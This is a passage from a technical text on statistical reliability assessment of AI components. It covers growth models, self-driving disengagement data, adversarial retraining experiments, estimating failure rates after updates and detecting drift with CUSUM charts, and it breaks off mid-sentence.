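The third assumption is a stable environment. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a main difference between AI and conventional software, because AI's performance depends more on its environment. Jelinski and Moranda's formula and the Goel-Okumoto curve only allow the failure rate to fall, so neither can represent drift that raises it.

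Some failures may remain however long developers test and fix the software. Bastani and Chen (1990) argued in *Assessment of the reliability of AI programs* that AI programs have intrinsic faults, which come from the limits of their methods rather than from mistakes in the code. They also pointed out that it can be hard to tell whether an AI program's output is correct. *A Software Reliability Model for Artificial Intelligence Programs* makes the same case. Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995) noted in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* that a system that must plan and act before a deadline may still fail after its developers have removed every bug.

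According to Hong, Lian and colleagues, Bastani and Chen's solution was to add a second, independent Poisson process with a constant rate. With the Goel-Okumoto curve as the declining part, the intensity becomes

λ(t) = ab·exp(−bt) + c

If c is 0.05 per hour in the earlier example, the total is 0.15 per hour after 230 hours and 0.06 after 460. It never falls below 0.05, while the original curve predicts 0.000045 at 1,000 hours. The two forms are hard to tell apart early on, when c is a small part of the total, but the choice between them determines whether a long test can ever reach a strict target.

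Bastani and Chen had hand-written heuristics in mind, but a trained network probably has a similar floor, caused for example by images too blurred for it to classify. A larger network or a better camera could lower the floor in one step, and compressing the network could raise it, so c, like the rest of the failure rate, is specific to a version.

### Disengagements of self-driving cars

The most widely studied field data on AI reliability come from California. Companies that test self-driving cars there with a human in the driver's seat must report every disengagement, meaning each time the car leaves autonomous mode and the human takes over. They also report the miles each car drives, a measure of exposure that most AI incident records lack. Since December 2017 the reports have included the date of each disengagement.

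In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) analysed four companies' reports covering December 2017 to November 2019.

| Company | Vehicles | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,000 | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279,000 | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 |
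| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 |

Their model gives vehicle i the intensity λ₀(t)·xᵢ(t), where t is days since the study began and xᵢ(t) is the vehicle's mileage that day. The baseline λ₀(t) is the company's disengagement rate per 1,000 miles, which all its vehicles share. They fitted Musa-Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull curves to each company's data, along with a spline that can take almost any shape as long as the running total never falls.

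Waymo's fitted rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 per 1,000 miles over the two years, Cruise's from 0.2 to 0.05, and Pony AI's from 10 to 0.1. Zoox's stayed at about 0.6, and its best-fitting standard curve, the Musa-Okumoto, reduced to a constant rate. The Gompertz curve fitted best for Waymo and Cruise. The Weibull fitted best for Pony AI, but none of the three curves tracked its observed events well. All of Pony AI's disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars with very low mileage, so the steep early decline is based on very little driving.

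A test found almost no differences between cars of the same company after allowing for mileage, which supports the assumption of a shared baseline. One would expect this if each fleet ran much the same software at any given time, although the data do not include software versions.

Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same 479 events with a simpler model. They added up each company's disengagements by month and let the rate per mile change by a constant proportion each month:

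expected disengagements = miles × exp(α + βt)

A negative β means that the rate is falling. Pan and colleagues checked for overdispersion before interpreting the slopes. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, but real monthly counts often vary more than that, and standard errors that ignore this are too small. They measured the excess with a ratio φ, which should be close to 1 for Poisson data, and multiplied each standard error by √φ. The last column below gives the change that each slope implies over 23 months, with a 95% interval, calculated from the slopes and their standard errors.

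| Company | Slope β per month | Standard error | φ | Implied change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | −0.021 | 0.016 | 2.03 | −38% (−70% to +27%) |
| Cruise | −0.072 | 0.012 | 1.09 | −81% (−89% to −67%) |
| Pony AI | −0.146 | 0.042 | 2.99 | −97% (−99% to −77%) |
| Zoox | +0.008 | 0.023 | 1.12 | +20% (−57% to +239%) |

The decline per mile is clear for Cruise and Pony AI but not for Waymo or Zoox. Waymo's decline looked borderline before the correction, when its standard error was 0.011. The correction increased that error, so Pan and colleagues advise continued monitoring rather than a report of progress. This does not really contradict the earlier finding that Waymo improved, since both analyses estimate a decline of roughly 40% to 50%. But given the extra scatter, Waymo's data are also consistent with a flat rate. Zoox drove so little that its data are consistent with anything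 from a halving to a tripling of its rate.

Pan and colleagues suggest that clustered months or changes in the fleet or routes might explain the extra scatter. Software releases could also explain it. If a release in March doubled the rate and another in May halved it, the monthly counts would scatter around a smooth trend more than expected under a Poisson model. Correcting for φ widens the intervals appropriately but does not show when the rate changed.

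Both analyses measure progress in calendar time. The expected number of disengagements scales with mileage, but λ₀ and exp(α + βt) change only with the date. A month without a release therefore counts as a month of progress, and a week with two releases counts as only a week. Hong, Lian and colleagues suggest using miles driven as the time scale for cars and the number of calls for an algorithm. Neither would solve this problem, because a release can change the rate from one mile or call to the next. The analyst needs release dates, which the California reports do not include.

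The disengagement rate is also a poor indicator of safety, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger, because the ride is uncomfortable or they don't trust the car in unfamiliar traffic. At other times neither the car nor the driver recognises a danger, and only luck prevents an accident. As the car improves, a driver who has not needed to intervene for weeks may trust it more and pay less attention, so disengagements can become rarer while the driver fails to respond to the remaining dangers. Zhao and colleagues add that publishing the rate gives companies a reason to improve the rate itself rather than safety.

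California has separate reports for collisions, and Pan and colleagues warn against pooling them with disengagements unless the model accounts for severity. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, fitted a Weibull growth curve to collisions separately. Their collision records identify the company but not the vehicle, so they cannot be used for the same check for differences between cars.

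### Forecasts against outcomes

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) tests how well growth models predict the next failure, whereas the two analyses above describe what happened over a period. It uses 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. After each disengagement, several models predicted how many miles the cars would drive before the next one. Waymo had reported only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the events at random within each month and repeated the analysis to see whether the placement affected the results.

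To judge calibration, they waited for each disengagement and then looked up the probability that the model had assigned to a gap that short or shorter. For a well-calibrated model, this probability should be below 10% in a tenth of cases and below 50% in half of them. The Goel-Okumoto model was too optimistic, since short gaps occurred more often than it predicted. The Littlewood-Verrall model was too pessimistic, and Musa-Okumoto was the best calibrated.

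The researchers then recalibrated the models, using each model's past errors to adjust its next forecast. This removed most of the bias and brought the forecasts closer together. Four of the five models then gave a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. The fifth, Goel-Okumoto, still overestimated reliability and was less accurate than the rest after the 400th event.

The method is more useful to an analyst than the ranking. Earlier studies of conventional software had found that choosing a model by how plausible its assumptions seem works poorly, and that no model is best for every product. A model can also forecast best for a while and then fall behind. The researchers therefore recommend running several models on a product's own history and checking each forecast against what happened. This is a fair defence of growth models, because a curve with unrealistic assumptions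 may still forecast well, and its users can check whether it does. However, they need many failures to do so, and most safety-critical components will never produce nearly as many as the 528 disengagements.

### A classifier retrained under attack

The California data do not show when the software changed. Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, ran a laboratory experiment that recorded every retraining. Zheng and colleagues describe the procedure. The experimenters trained an image classifier on 50,000 photographs in ten categories until it reached a set accuracy, for example 70%. They used another 10,000 photographs to create adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make the classifier fail. They made these images with two standard attack methods at varying strengths. They then tested the classifier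 on a mixture of clean and altered images, counted the misclassifications, retrained it on the mixture and repeated the cycle about 30 times.

Their growth model includes covariates, measured conditions that may explain why some rounds have more failures than others. The candidates included the strength of the attack, the share of images from each attack method and the learning rate used in retraining. The expected number of failures by round t is

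m(t) = ω · Σₗ₌₁ᵗ [1 − (1 − h(l))^g(l)] · Πₛ₌₁ˡ⁻¹ (1 − h(s))^g(s)

Here ω is the number of failures that endless testing would find, and h(l) is the baseline probability that a failure not yet found appears in round l. The factor g(l), an exponential function of the covariates, raises or lowers that probability. The product on the right is the probability that the failure did not appear in any earlier round. If g is always 1 and h is constant, the formula reduces to ω[1 − (1 − h)ᵗ], the discrete-time form of the Goel-Okumoto curve.

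The researchers fitted several versions of h to the first 90% of the rounds and used them to predict the rest. Models with covariates described cumulative misclassifications more accurately than models without them. This supports recording the conditions of each test, since in a model based only on time, a round of weak attacks would look like an improvement in the classifier.

The experiment gives less support to the idea of growth through fault removal. An attacker can always generate more altered images, so it is hard to say what total ω refers to. The classifier's accuracy also fell under attack before retraining brought it back up, a pattern that a model of steady improvement cannot represent. The researchers used a second model for that, which they call a resilience model. It starts each round from the accuracy in the previous round and adds a change that depends on the covariates:

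r(t) = r(t−1) + Δr(t)

Here Δr can be positive or negative. The best version was a linear regression with interactions between covariates. The resilience model describes changes from round to round, which is closer to what an analyst needs after an update. But its estimates come from one small classifier and an attack schedule the researchers designed, so they do not show how much an ordinary update would change the failure rate of a system in service.

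### When to use a growth curve

Zhao and colleagues' main objection to growth models is that even a model with an excellent record gives no strong assurance about the newest version of the software. A downward trend in the failure rate does not show that every update was an improvement, and if the latest release is much worse, the forecast stays the same until failures are observed. Zhao and colleagues consider this a problem for all software, and a greater one for systems with large learned components.

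The constructed detector from the collision example shows how large the error can be. Version A should miss 100 obstacles in its 500,000 demands, and version B should miss 30 in the next 300,000. A Goel-Okumoto curve through both totals, with *a* about 176 and *b* about 0.17 per 100,000 demands, predicts 13 misses in the next 200,000 demands. Version C produces about 160. On the day of C's release, the curve gives a miss rate of 0.8 in 10,000, so the fault tree gives 1.8 collisions per million demands instead of the correct 9.

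The curve is also wrong about version A. It implies that A's miss rate fell from 3.0 to 1.3 in 10,000 during its time in service, when A never changed and its rate was 2 throughout. A model with one constant rate per version would fit better:

λ(t) = λᵥ while version v is in service

An analyst who has release dates can test for such steps. Zheng and colleagues give the general form for covariates in a Poisson process, λ₀(t)·exp(β·x), and x can mark which version was running. If a version's coefficient clearly differs from zero, a smooth curve alone would hide a step. Pan and colleagues list growth models with version as a covariate as a direction for future research. The test needs enough failures before and after each release, and a component that rarely fails will not provide them.

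For planning, a growth curve is often good enough. A test manager deciding how many cars and safety drivers to book for next year needs a rough forecast of disengagements, and a forecast that is wrong by half costs money but endangers no one. Zhao and colleagues recommend growth models for this purpose. Growth models are also reasonable for the conventional code around a learned component, provided its developers make many small repairs and test it under realistic conditions. This use requires recording the code's failures separately from the learned component's errors.

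In a fault tree, it is safer to estimate a learned component's failure probability separately for each version than to rely on a trend across versions after retraining, a change of prompt or any other update that can alter the component's behaviour broadly. This holds even though each new version's record starts with no data. Zhao and colleagues say that using the trend might be justified if there were a sound empirical argument that every update makes hazardous failures rarer. They suggest that limits on how the system trains, simulator tests before each release and libraries of regression tests might help to support such an argument, but they also say that nobody has yet found one and that it may be infeasible.

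They do allow the curve a smaller role on release day, as a source of prior belief about the new version. The analyst would combine that belief with test results through conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the worst conclusion consistent with what the assessor can defend. The curve would first have to forecast hazardous events rather than every disengagement, so the analyst would need to remove harmless takeovers from the data and add the dangers that nobody noticed. The curve's high-confidence bounds would also need a record of being accurate. If its 99% bounds on the failure rate have held only 90% of the time, they are too optimistic to use without correction. Researchers have rarely checked growth models at that level of confidence.

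## Estimating the failure rate after an update

After an update, the analyst has a long failure record for the old version and a short one for the new version. The new version's record is the better starting point, because using it requires no assumption about how the two versions are related.

### The new version's own record

If a version misses x obstacles in n demands, its estimated miss rate is x/n. The precision of that estimate depends almost entirely on x. When failures are rare and independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and a 95% interval contains the average counts reasonably compatible with x. Its lower limit is the average at which x or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the average at which x or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by n gives an interval for the miss rate.

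For the constructed detector, suppose each version produces exactly the number of misses expected of it:

| Record | Misses | Demands | Misses per 10,000 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version A | 100 | 500,000 | 2 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| Version B | 30 | 300,000 | 1 | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| Version C, early | 2 | 2,500 | 8 | 1.0 to 29 |
| Version C, later | 8 | 10,000 | 8 | 3.5 to 16 |
| Version C, complete | 160 | 200,000 | 8 | 6.8 to 9.3 |

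After 2,500 demands, C's interval still includes the true rates of both A and B. The count must also include misses that the backup brake made harmless, so someone has to check for missed detections, not just crashes.

With no failures, x/n is zero, which is useless in a fault tree. The analyst can still use the upper limit of 3/n from earlier, known as the rule of three. A version with miss rate p has a probability of about exp(−np) of handling n demands without a miss. This probability is 5% when np = −ln(0.05), or almost exactly 3, so a version with a miss rate above 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of no misses in n demands.

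If a version has no misses in 2,000 demands, the upper limit on its failure rate is 15 misses in 10,000. Version C misses 8 in 10,000, so its probability of completing a 2,000-demand trial without a miss is exp(−1.6), or about one in five. The upper limit would still be correct, since 8 is below 15, but an operator who treats "no misses in 2,000" as approval would release a version that misses eight times as often as B.

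A trial that allows no misses needs about 3,700 demands to reject C 95% of the time, but it would also reject A more than half the time and B almost a third of the time. It is better to allow some misses. For example, passing a trial of 97,000 demands with at most 12 misses would show with 95% confidence that a version's rate is below 2 in 10,000. B would pass about four times in five, and C would almost never pass.

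All these figures assume independent demands. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) give reasons to doubt this. A self-driving car may make several mistakes in a row when driving conditions suddenly change, and a fault that corrupts a program's internal state can make the next failure more likely. If 2,000 demands came from 40 drives and misses cluster within drives, the effective sample size may be closer to 40 than 2,000.

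### Limits on very low failure rates

The same arithmetic limits what testing can prove. A target of one failure in 10 million demands requires 30 million demands without a failure, and the count starts again with each new version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined this problem for conventional software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They considered an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and has watched it run for a time t₀ without failure. The probability that it runs for a further time t without failure is

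t₀ / (t₀ + t)

By this estimate, a component that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of lasting as long again before it fails, and a one in eleven chance of lasting another ten times as long. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failing.

When testing is too short to demonstrate the required reliability, an assessor can draw on prior belief, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must already believe in the million-hour figure before the test begins. They looked for other evidence that could justify such a belief, including good development methods, similar products and formal proofs, and found that each helped only modestly.

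They preferred designs that do not need such reliable software. UK nuclear guidelines of the time did not let assessors assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so separate protection systems were necessary. The backup brake in the constructed vehicle serves the same purpose.

### Comparing two versions

An operator deciding whether to withdraw an update needs to know whether the new version is worse than the old one, and can often find out before either rate is precise. The method is to take the total number of failures and ask how they should divide between the versions. If the new version's failure rate is r times the old one's, each failure comes from the new version with probability

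q = r·n(new) / (r·n(new) + n(old))

If the rates are equal, r is 1 and q is simply the new version's share of the exposure.

Suppose C replaces B and misses 2 obstacles in its first 2,500 demands. C has handled 0.8% of the two versions' combined demands, so if they were equally good, it would have about a 3% chance of at least 2 of the 32 misses. If C has missed 8 obstacles after 10,000 demands, the chance of it having at least that many misses if the versions were equally good is less than 1 in 10,000, and the 95% interval for r runs from about 3 to 18. C's expected number of collisions over those 10,000 demands is 0.09, so engineers can detect the regression from misses well before they could from collisions.

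If the operator can run both versions on the same recorded demands, a comparison needs even less data. Only flips matter, and if the versions are equally good, a flip is as likely to be positive as negative. The earlier example of 100,000 obstacles had 6 negative and 12 positive flips. Equally good versions would produce a split at least this favourable to the new version about 12% of the time, so the apparent 30% reduction in misses is not yet established.

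### Staged rollouts

A comparison of failures before and after an update also includes the effects of anything else that changed on the same date. If version C is released when the autumn fog begins, the analyst cannot tell from the dates alone how much of the increase in failures C caused. In a staged rollout, the operator installs the new version on a small share of vehicles while the rest keep the old one, so both versions operate in the same weather. Software companies call this a canary test.

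*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a canary test as a controlled experiment that randomly assigns users to the current or the new software. Its model allows the event rate to vary over time. If fog, for example, multiplies the failure rates of both versions by the same factor, the factor cancels out of the formula for q, and the analyst does not need to know it. If fog affects one version more than the other, r depends on the weather, and the analyst should estimate r separately for fog and clear conditions.

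Random assignment is necessary for this to work. An operator who sends the update first to its newest cars or quietest routes is comparing cars and routes as well as versions. Even with random assignment, the analyst should compare the versions within each stage before combining stages. Take two sign detectors that both miss 1 sign per 1,000 in clear weather and 20 per 1,000 in fog:

| | Old version | New version |
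| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear week, 1% on new version | 99 misses in 99,000 | 1 miss in 1,000 |
| Foggy week, 50% on new version | 1,000 misses in 50,000 | 1,000 misses in 50,000 |
| Combined, per 1,000 signs | 7.4 | 19.6 |

The combined figures make the new version look almost three times as bad, only because it handled most of its signs in fog.

Operators watch a rollout continuously so that they can stop it early, but checking the results repeatedly raises the false alarm rate of a standard statistical test. A test with a 5% false alarm rate for a single check has a rate of nearly 20% if the operator checks ten times as the data accumulate. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), which includes two case studies from Netflix, uses tests that stay valid however often the operator checks. The tests also stop once any remaining difference is too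 small to matter in practice, so the operator can plan for a maximum sample size. For a safety component, the operator needs the fault tree to decide which differences are too small to matter, because a difference that a video service can ignore may double the number of collisions.

### How much of the old record to keep

The old version's operating record is often a hundred times longer than the new one's, so using it is very tempting. The simplest policy is to ignore it. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that the functional safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They consider this too strict, because a small change can greatly reduce reliability but rarely does. The old record is therefore still relevant, though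 it is hard to quantify how much.

Discarding the test record after an update can be less cautious than keeping it. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) report a 1997 result by Bev Littlewood and David Wright about a program that fails during its acceptance test. Suppose the program must have a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands, and the assessor starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely. The program then needs to handle 4,602 demands without a failure. Suppose it fails once and the developers fix the fault. If the assessor discards the record and starts again, the whole test takes at most 9,204 demands. If the assessor keeps the record and assumes the fix changed nothing, it takes 9,229. Starting again is the easier standard because it discards the failure along with the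 successes.

The opposite policy is to count the entire old record as if it belonged to the new version. This is reasonable when there is a written argument that the update cannot change the failure rate. Otherwise the old record can outweigh the new one, as it did when the pooled rate hid version C's misses.

Between these extremes, an analyst can count a fraction of the old record. The calculation uses a gamma distribution to represent belief about the rate, as in Littlewood and Strigini's paper. Its two parameters, a and b, act like a failures already seen in b demands. After x failures in n further demands, the expected rate is

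(a + x) / (b + n)

A power prior multiplies the old failures and the old exposure by the same discount factor, between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.1, B's 30 misses in 300,000 demands count as 3 misses in 30,000.

Partial pooling instead treats each version's rate as a draw from a distribution that all the versions share, and estimates that distribution from their records. An analyst might conclude that versions of this detector average 1.5 misses in 10,000 demands, with a standard deviation of 1 in 10,000. A gamma distribution with that mean and standard deviation is equivalent to a record of 2.25 misses in 15,000 demands.

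The table gives the resulting estimates for version C, in misses per 10,000. Its true rate is 8.

| Use of earlier records | After 2,000 demands with no misses | After 10,000 demands with 8 misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 (upper limit 15) | 8.0 |
| B's record at 1% | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Partial pooling | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| B's record at 10% | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| All of B's record | 1.0 | 1.2 |

A discount reduces the weight of the old record but doesn't move it towards a worse rate. Whatever the discount, B's record still centres on 1 in 10,000, so it always pulls the estimate for C towards that rate. Analysts also have to choose the size of the discount mostly by judgment. They can try to estimate it from how well the two records agree, but the new record contains little information about that when an estimate is needed most.

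Partial pooling is better justified, because the differences between past versions show how much a new one might differ. But three or four versions give very little information about the spread, and the model pulls the estimate for an unusually bad version towards those for the ordinary ones. Littlewood and Wright (1996) calculated how much this kind of evidence can help in *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products*. If three earlier products had each handled 10 million demands without a failure, the chance that a fourth would do the same was about 75% across eight broad priors. If the fourth had already handled 10 million demands without a failure, its chance of handling another 10 million without one was about 94% to 96% without the evidence from the other products, and 98% or 99% with it.

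Their model also assumes that, before seeing any data, the assessor has no reason to expect one product to be more reliable than another. This assumption does not fit updates well, because the developer chose each one hoping it would be an improvement. The next approach takes as an input a stated degree of confidence that the update is an improvement.

### A worst-case bound from "no worse"

Regulators already use informal versions of the claim that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) examined how much such a claim supports confidence in the new system's reliability, in numerical terms.

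Suppose the assessor knows that the old system's failure probability is p and has confidence c that the new one's is no higher. Conservative Bayesian inference considers every distribution of belief that fits these two statements and takes the one with the worst result. If the new system is no worse, the worst case is that it is exactly as bad as the old one, at p. If it is worse, nothing in the two statements limits how much worse, so the worst case is that it fails on every demand. The expected failure probability is therefore at most

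c·p + (1 − c)·1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

With version A's p of 0.0002 and c = 0.9, the bound is about 0.10, and almost all of it comes from the 10% doubt. In the constructed fault tree, that means about 1,000 collisions per million demands instead of 3. To keep the bound below twice the old rate, the assessor would need c above 0.9998, so the doubt about the update would have to be smaller than the old failure probability.

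In practice, the assessor does not know p exactly. If the assessor is only 97.5% sure that A's rate is below 2.4 in 10,000, they must subtract the remaining 2.5% from c, which raises the bound to about 0.125.

Nobody expects a retrained detector to miss every obstacle, and a short test is enough to rule that out. After n clean demands, the formula weights each possible rate by its chance of producing a clean record. The worst case is then a version bad enough to matter but good enough to have passed. For A's rate of 2 in 10,000, the bounds in misses per 10,000 are:

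| Clean demands | Bound with c = 0.9 | Bound with c = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,002 | 5,001 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 30 |
| 2,000 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.04 | 2.3 |

The first hundred clean demands account for most of the fall in the bound, and after 2,000 the choice of c makes only a modest difference. However, the bound never falls below 2, because "no worse" allows the new system to be exactly as bad as the old one, and no amount of clean testing can rule that out. Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor can get below this floor by stating some probability that the old system is much better than p, or even free of faults. That won't help with version A, because it has missed 100 obstacles in 500,000 demands.

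The bound of 2.2 is an average over the assessor's beliefs, so it can be low even when the new version is bad. With c = 0.9, the worst case after 2,000 clean demands assigns a probability of about 4% to a version that misses 7 in 10,000, which is almost exactly version C's miss rate. If the update is C, the fault tree will understate the detector's miss rate by a factor of almost four, even though the assessor calculated the bound correctly.

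### Why the old distribution is an optimistic prior

Littlewood and colleagues prove that starting with the same beliefs about the new system as about the old one can be optimistic once testing begins, although an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse might think it cautious.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the old system's failure probability is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, with equal chances. The update leaves a good system unchanged and improves a bad one to 1 in 1,000, so the new system is no worse than the old. It then passes 1,000 demands without a failure. If we assume the new system has the old system's possible failure probabilities, this result nearly rules out the bad case, because a system that fails 1 time in 100 would almost never pass, and the expected failure probability is 1.0 in 10,000. But a bad system that has been improved passes 37% of the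 time, so the correct expected value is 3.6 in 10,000.

If an update replaces a terrible system, which would have failed the test, with a mediocre one, which often passes, then a clean test is weaker evidence about the new system than it would have been about the old one. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' numerical examples, the distribution for the old system's probability of failure per demand has a mean of about 1 in 1,000, and the new system is certain to be no worse. After 100,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case expected probability of failure for the new system is 2.6 in 100,000. Using the old distribution as the prior gives 0.9 in 100,000, which understates the worst case by a factor of nearly three.

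### When the record contains failures

A single miss makes the simple "no worse" bound useless. The two statements allow a 90% chance that the new version never fails. A miss rules that out, so all the probability moves to the other 10%, where the version may fail on almost every demand. The worst-case bound is then close to 1, however many successes are also observed.

Salako and Muhammad found the same effect for a single system and extended conservative Bayesian inference to deal with it. The assessor has to state probabilities for at least three ranges of failure probability, including one too low to be credible. In the constructed example, the assessor only needs to add that every version misses at least 1 obstacle in a million. With c = 0.9, one miss in 2,000 demands then gives a bound of about 17 in 10,000, compared with 2.2 in 10,000 for no misses.

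This caution requires much more testing. Under the uniform prior, showing a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands took 4,602 clean demands. Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges, assumed nothing about the shape of the distribution within each range, and took the worst case. They then needed between 39,000 and 47,000 clean demands, depending on the ranges. With one failure, they needed between 52,000 and 63,000 demands, compared with 9,229 under the uniform prior.

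Their method assesses one system at a time. Salako and colleagues (2021) had listed as future work the case where failures have occurred in both the old and the new version, which is the normal case for a learned component.

The 2021 paper also shows that a longer record from the old system does not always help. In its example, a self-driving car must have fewer than one fatal event per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. Before testing, the company is 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than that. Assessed without the old system's record, the car would need 75.5 million miles without a fatality. Between about 10 million and a billion miles, a longer old record mostly reduced this requirement. A very short old record raised it above 75.5 million miles, and one of more than 10 billion miles made it enormous.

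The cause is that the stated assumptions allow the belief that, if the old system is extremely good, the new one is just bad enough to miss the target. This belief gets more weight as the old system's record improves. Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject it as absurd. They recommend looking for evidence that excludes it and adding that evidence to the assumptions. They warn against trying several formulations and keeping whichever gives the most favourable result.

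### Whether a retrained model is "no worse"

These methods depend on c, but Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified it. Salako and colleagues describe six situations that could support a claim of improvement. None involves retraining, but several have counterparts for learned components.

The most convincing is an added safety monitor. If the old system stays as it was and an independent monitor can also trigger the safe action, the new system fails only on demands where the old one would have failed too. It is then no worse whatever the operational profile, apart from a small risk that the monitor introduces a fault of its own. Lowering a detector's threshold has the same property for misses, since every obstacle that scored above the old threshold also scores above the new one. (It may increase false alarms, which need a separate basic event.)

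Retraining lacks this property, as the negative flips in Yan and colleagues' image classifiers showed. Another of the six situations, the repair of known defects, is also a poor match for retraining. Confidence after a repair depends on how often similar repairs have made things worse, and retraining is not a local repair. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that c = 0.5 is a cautious choice for bug fixes, because fixes are more likely to help than to harm. But Littlewood and Strigini note that in some large, mature systems, a fix eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

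A better training process is also weak evidence that an update is no worse, because it makes good versions more likely in general but a particular version may still be unusually poor. The developer's history can give a rough probability that the next update will be no worse. Starting from a uniform prior, if s of n past updates were no worse, this probability is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Ten good updates in a row give 0.92. The constructed detector has had one good update and one bad one, which gives 0.5. This estimate assumes that the next update resembles the earlier ones and that somebody knows which of those were no worse, which takes many failures to establish.

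Stress testing can mislead for a different reason. Salako and colleagues consider tests that contain a larger share of difficult demands than real use does, so the failure rate should be higher in testing than in service. That may no longer hold after retraining, because different demands may be difficult. The retrained sign detector in the earlier example is worse in clear weather, but a test made up mostly of fog would show an improvement even if the airport's weather were mostly clear.

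An analyst can defend the claim that a retrained model is no worse than the old version by running both on the same representative demands and counting the flips. With 6 negative flips (only the new version fails), 12 positive flips (only the old version fails) and a uniform prior on the share of flips that are negative, the probability that the new version is no worse is about 0.92. The analyst cannot also count these demands as failure-free testing, because that would use the same evidence twice.

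When flip counts are available, the analyst can estimate the new rate directly instead of using the worst-case bound. For a detector that only answers yes or no, people need to label only the demands on which the two versions disagree, here 18 of the 100,000. The old rate, from version A's service record, is 2.0 in 10,000, and the flips lower it by 0.6. The estimate for the new version is therefore 1.4 in 10,000, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 2.3.

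This method uses all of the old record without assuming that the update was harmless. The recorded demands must match the operational profile under which the old rate was estimated. The recordings also come from vehicles that the old version was helping to drive, so they may lack situations that only the new version would get into. A staged rollout can reveal those situations. The method saves few labels for generative models, because their answers differ in wording on almost every request.

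## Detecting and estimating drift between updates

A machine learning component's failure rate depends on both its version and its operational profile, so an estimate can go out of date between updates if the profile changes. How soon an analyst notices the change, and how well they can estimate the new rate, depends mostly on the data they have. Some operators find out within days whether each output was right, while others never find out.

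### How the rate moves

Suppose that version A of the constructed detector misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 by day and 11 in 10,000 at night. When 10% of demands come at night, its overall miss rate per 10,000 is the familiar 2:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2

If the operator adds a late-evening service and the night share rises to 30%, the rate doubles:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 11 = 4

The fault tree then gives 5 collisions per million demands instead of 3.

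A change in the correct answer raises the failure rate within a situation. Suppose the operator decides that the vehicle must also stop for cardboard boxes, which the detector learned to ignore. If 1 demand in 10,000 now involves a box, version A's failure rate rises from its original 2 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 on the day of the decision.

Researchers often call both changes "concept drift". Martinez, Viles and Cabrejas (2021), in *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance*, define it as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, and distinguish sudden, gradual and recurring drift. Opening a service in a new city causes sudden drift, a late-evening service that slowly gains customers causes gradual drift, and the long nights of each winter cause recurring drift.

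An analyst who compares each month only with the month before can miss gradual drift. If the night share grows by two percentage points a month, the miss rate rises by only 0.2 in 10,000 each month, but after ten months it has doubled. Comparing every month with a fixed reference period avoids this. Seasonal drift causes the opposite problem, because comparing one January with the next shows no change. Martinez and colleagues therefore measure both how much conditions differ between the start and end of a period and how much they changed in total along the way.

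### Counting labelled failures

If someone checks the outputs, the analyst can watch the failures themselves. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is a standard method. It keeps a running score that rises with each failure and falls with exposure, so that a small excess of failures builds up until it becomes visible. To detect a doubling of version A's rate from 2 to 4 in 10,000, the chart works as follows:

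1. Start the score at 0.
2. Subtract 1/3,466 for every demand, but never let the score fall below 0.
3. Add 1 for every miss.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 6.

The amount in the second step is (p₁ − p₀)/ln(p₁/p₀), where p₀ is the normal rate and p₁ the rate to detect. It equals 2.9 misses per 10,000 demands, which is between the two rates, so the score tends to fall while the rate is 2 per 10,000 and rise once it is 4. The floor at 0 keeps a long good period from pushing the score far below 0, which would delay a later alarm.

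The alarm level sets the balance between false alarms and delay. These averages come from treating misses as independent and starting the score at 0 when the rate doubles:

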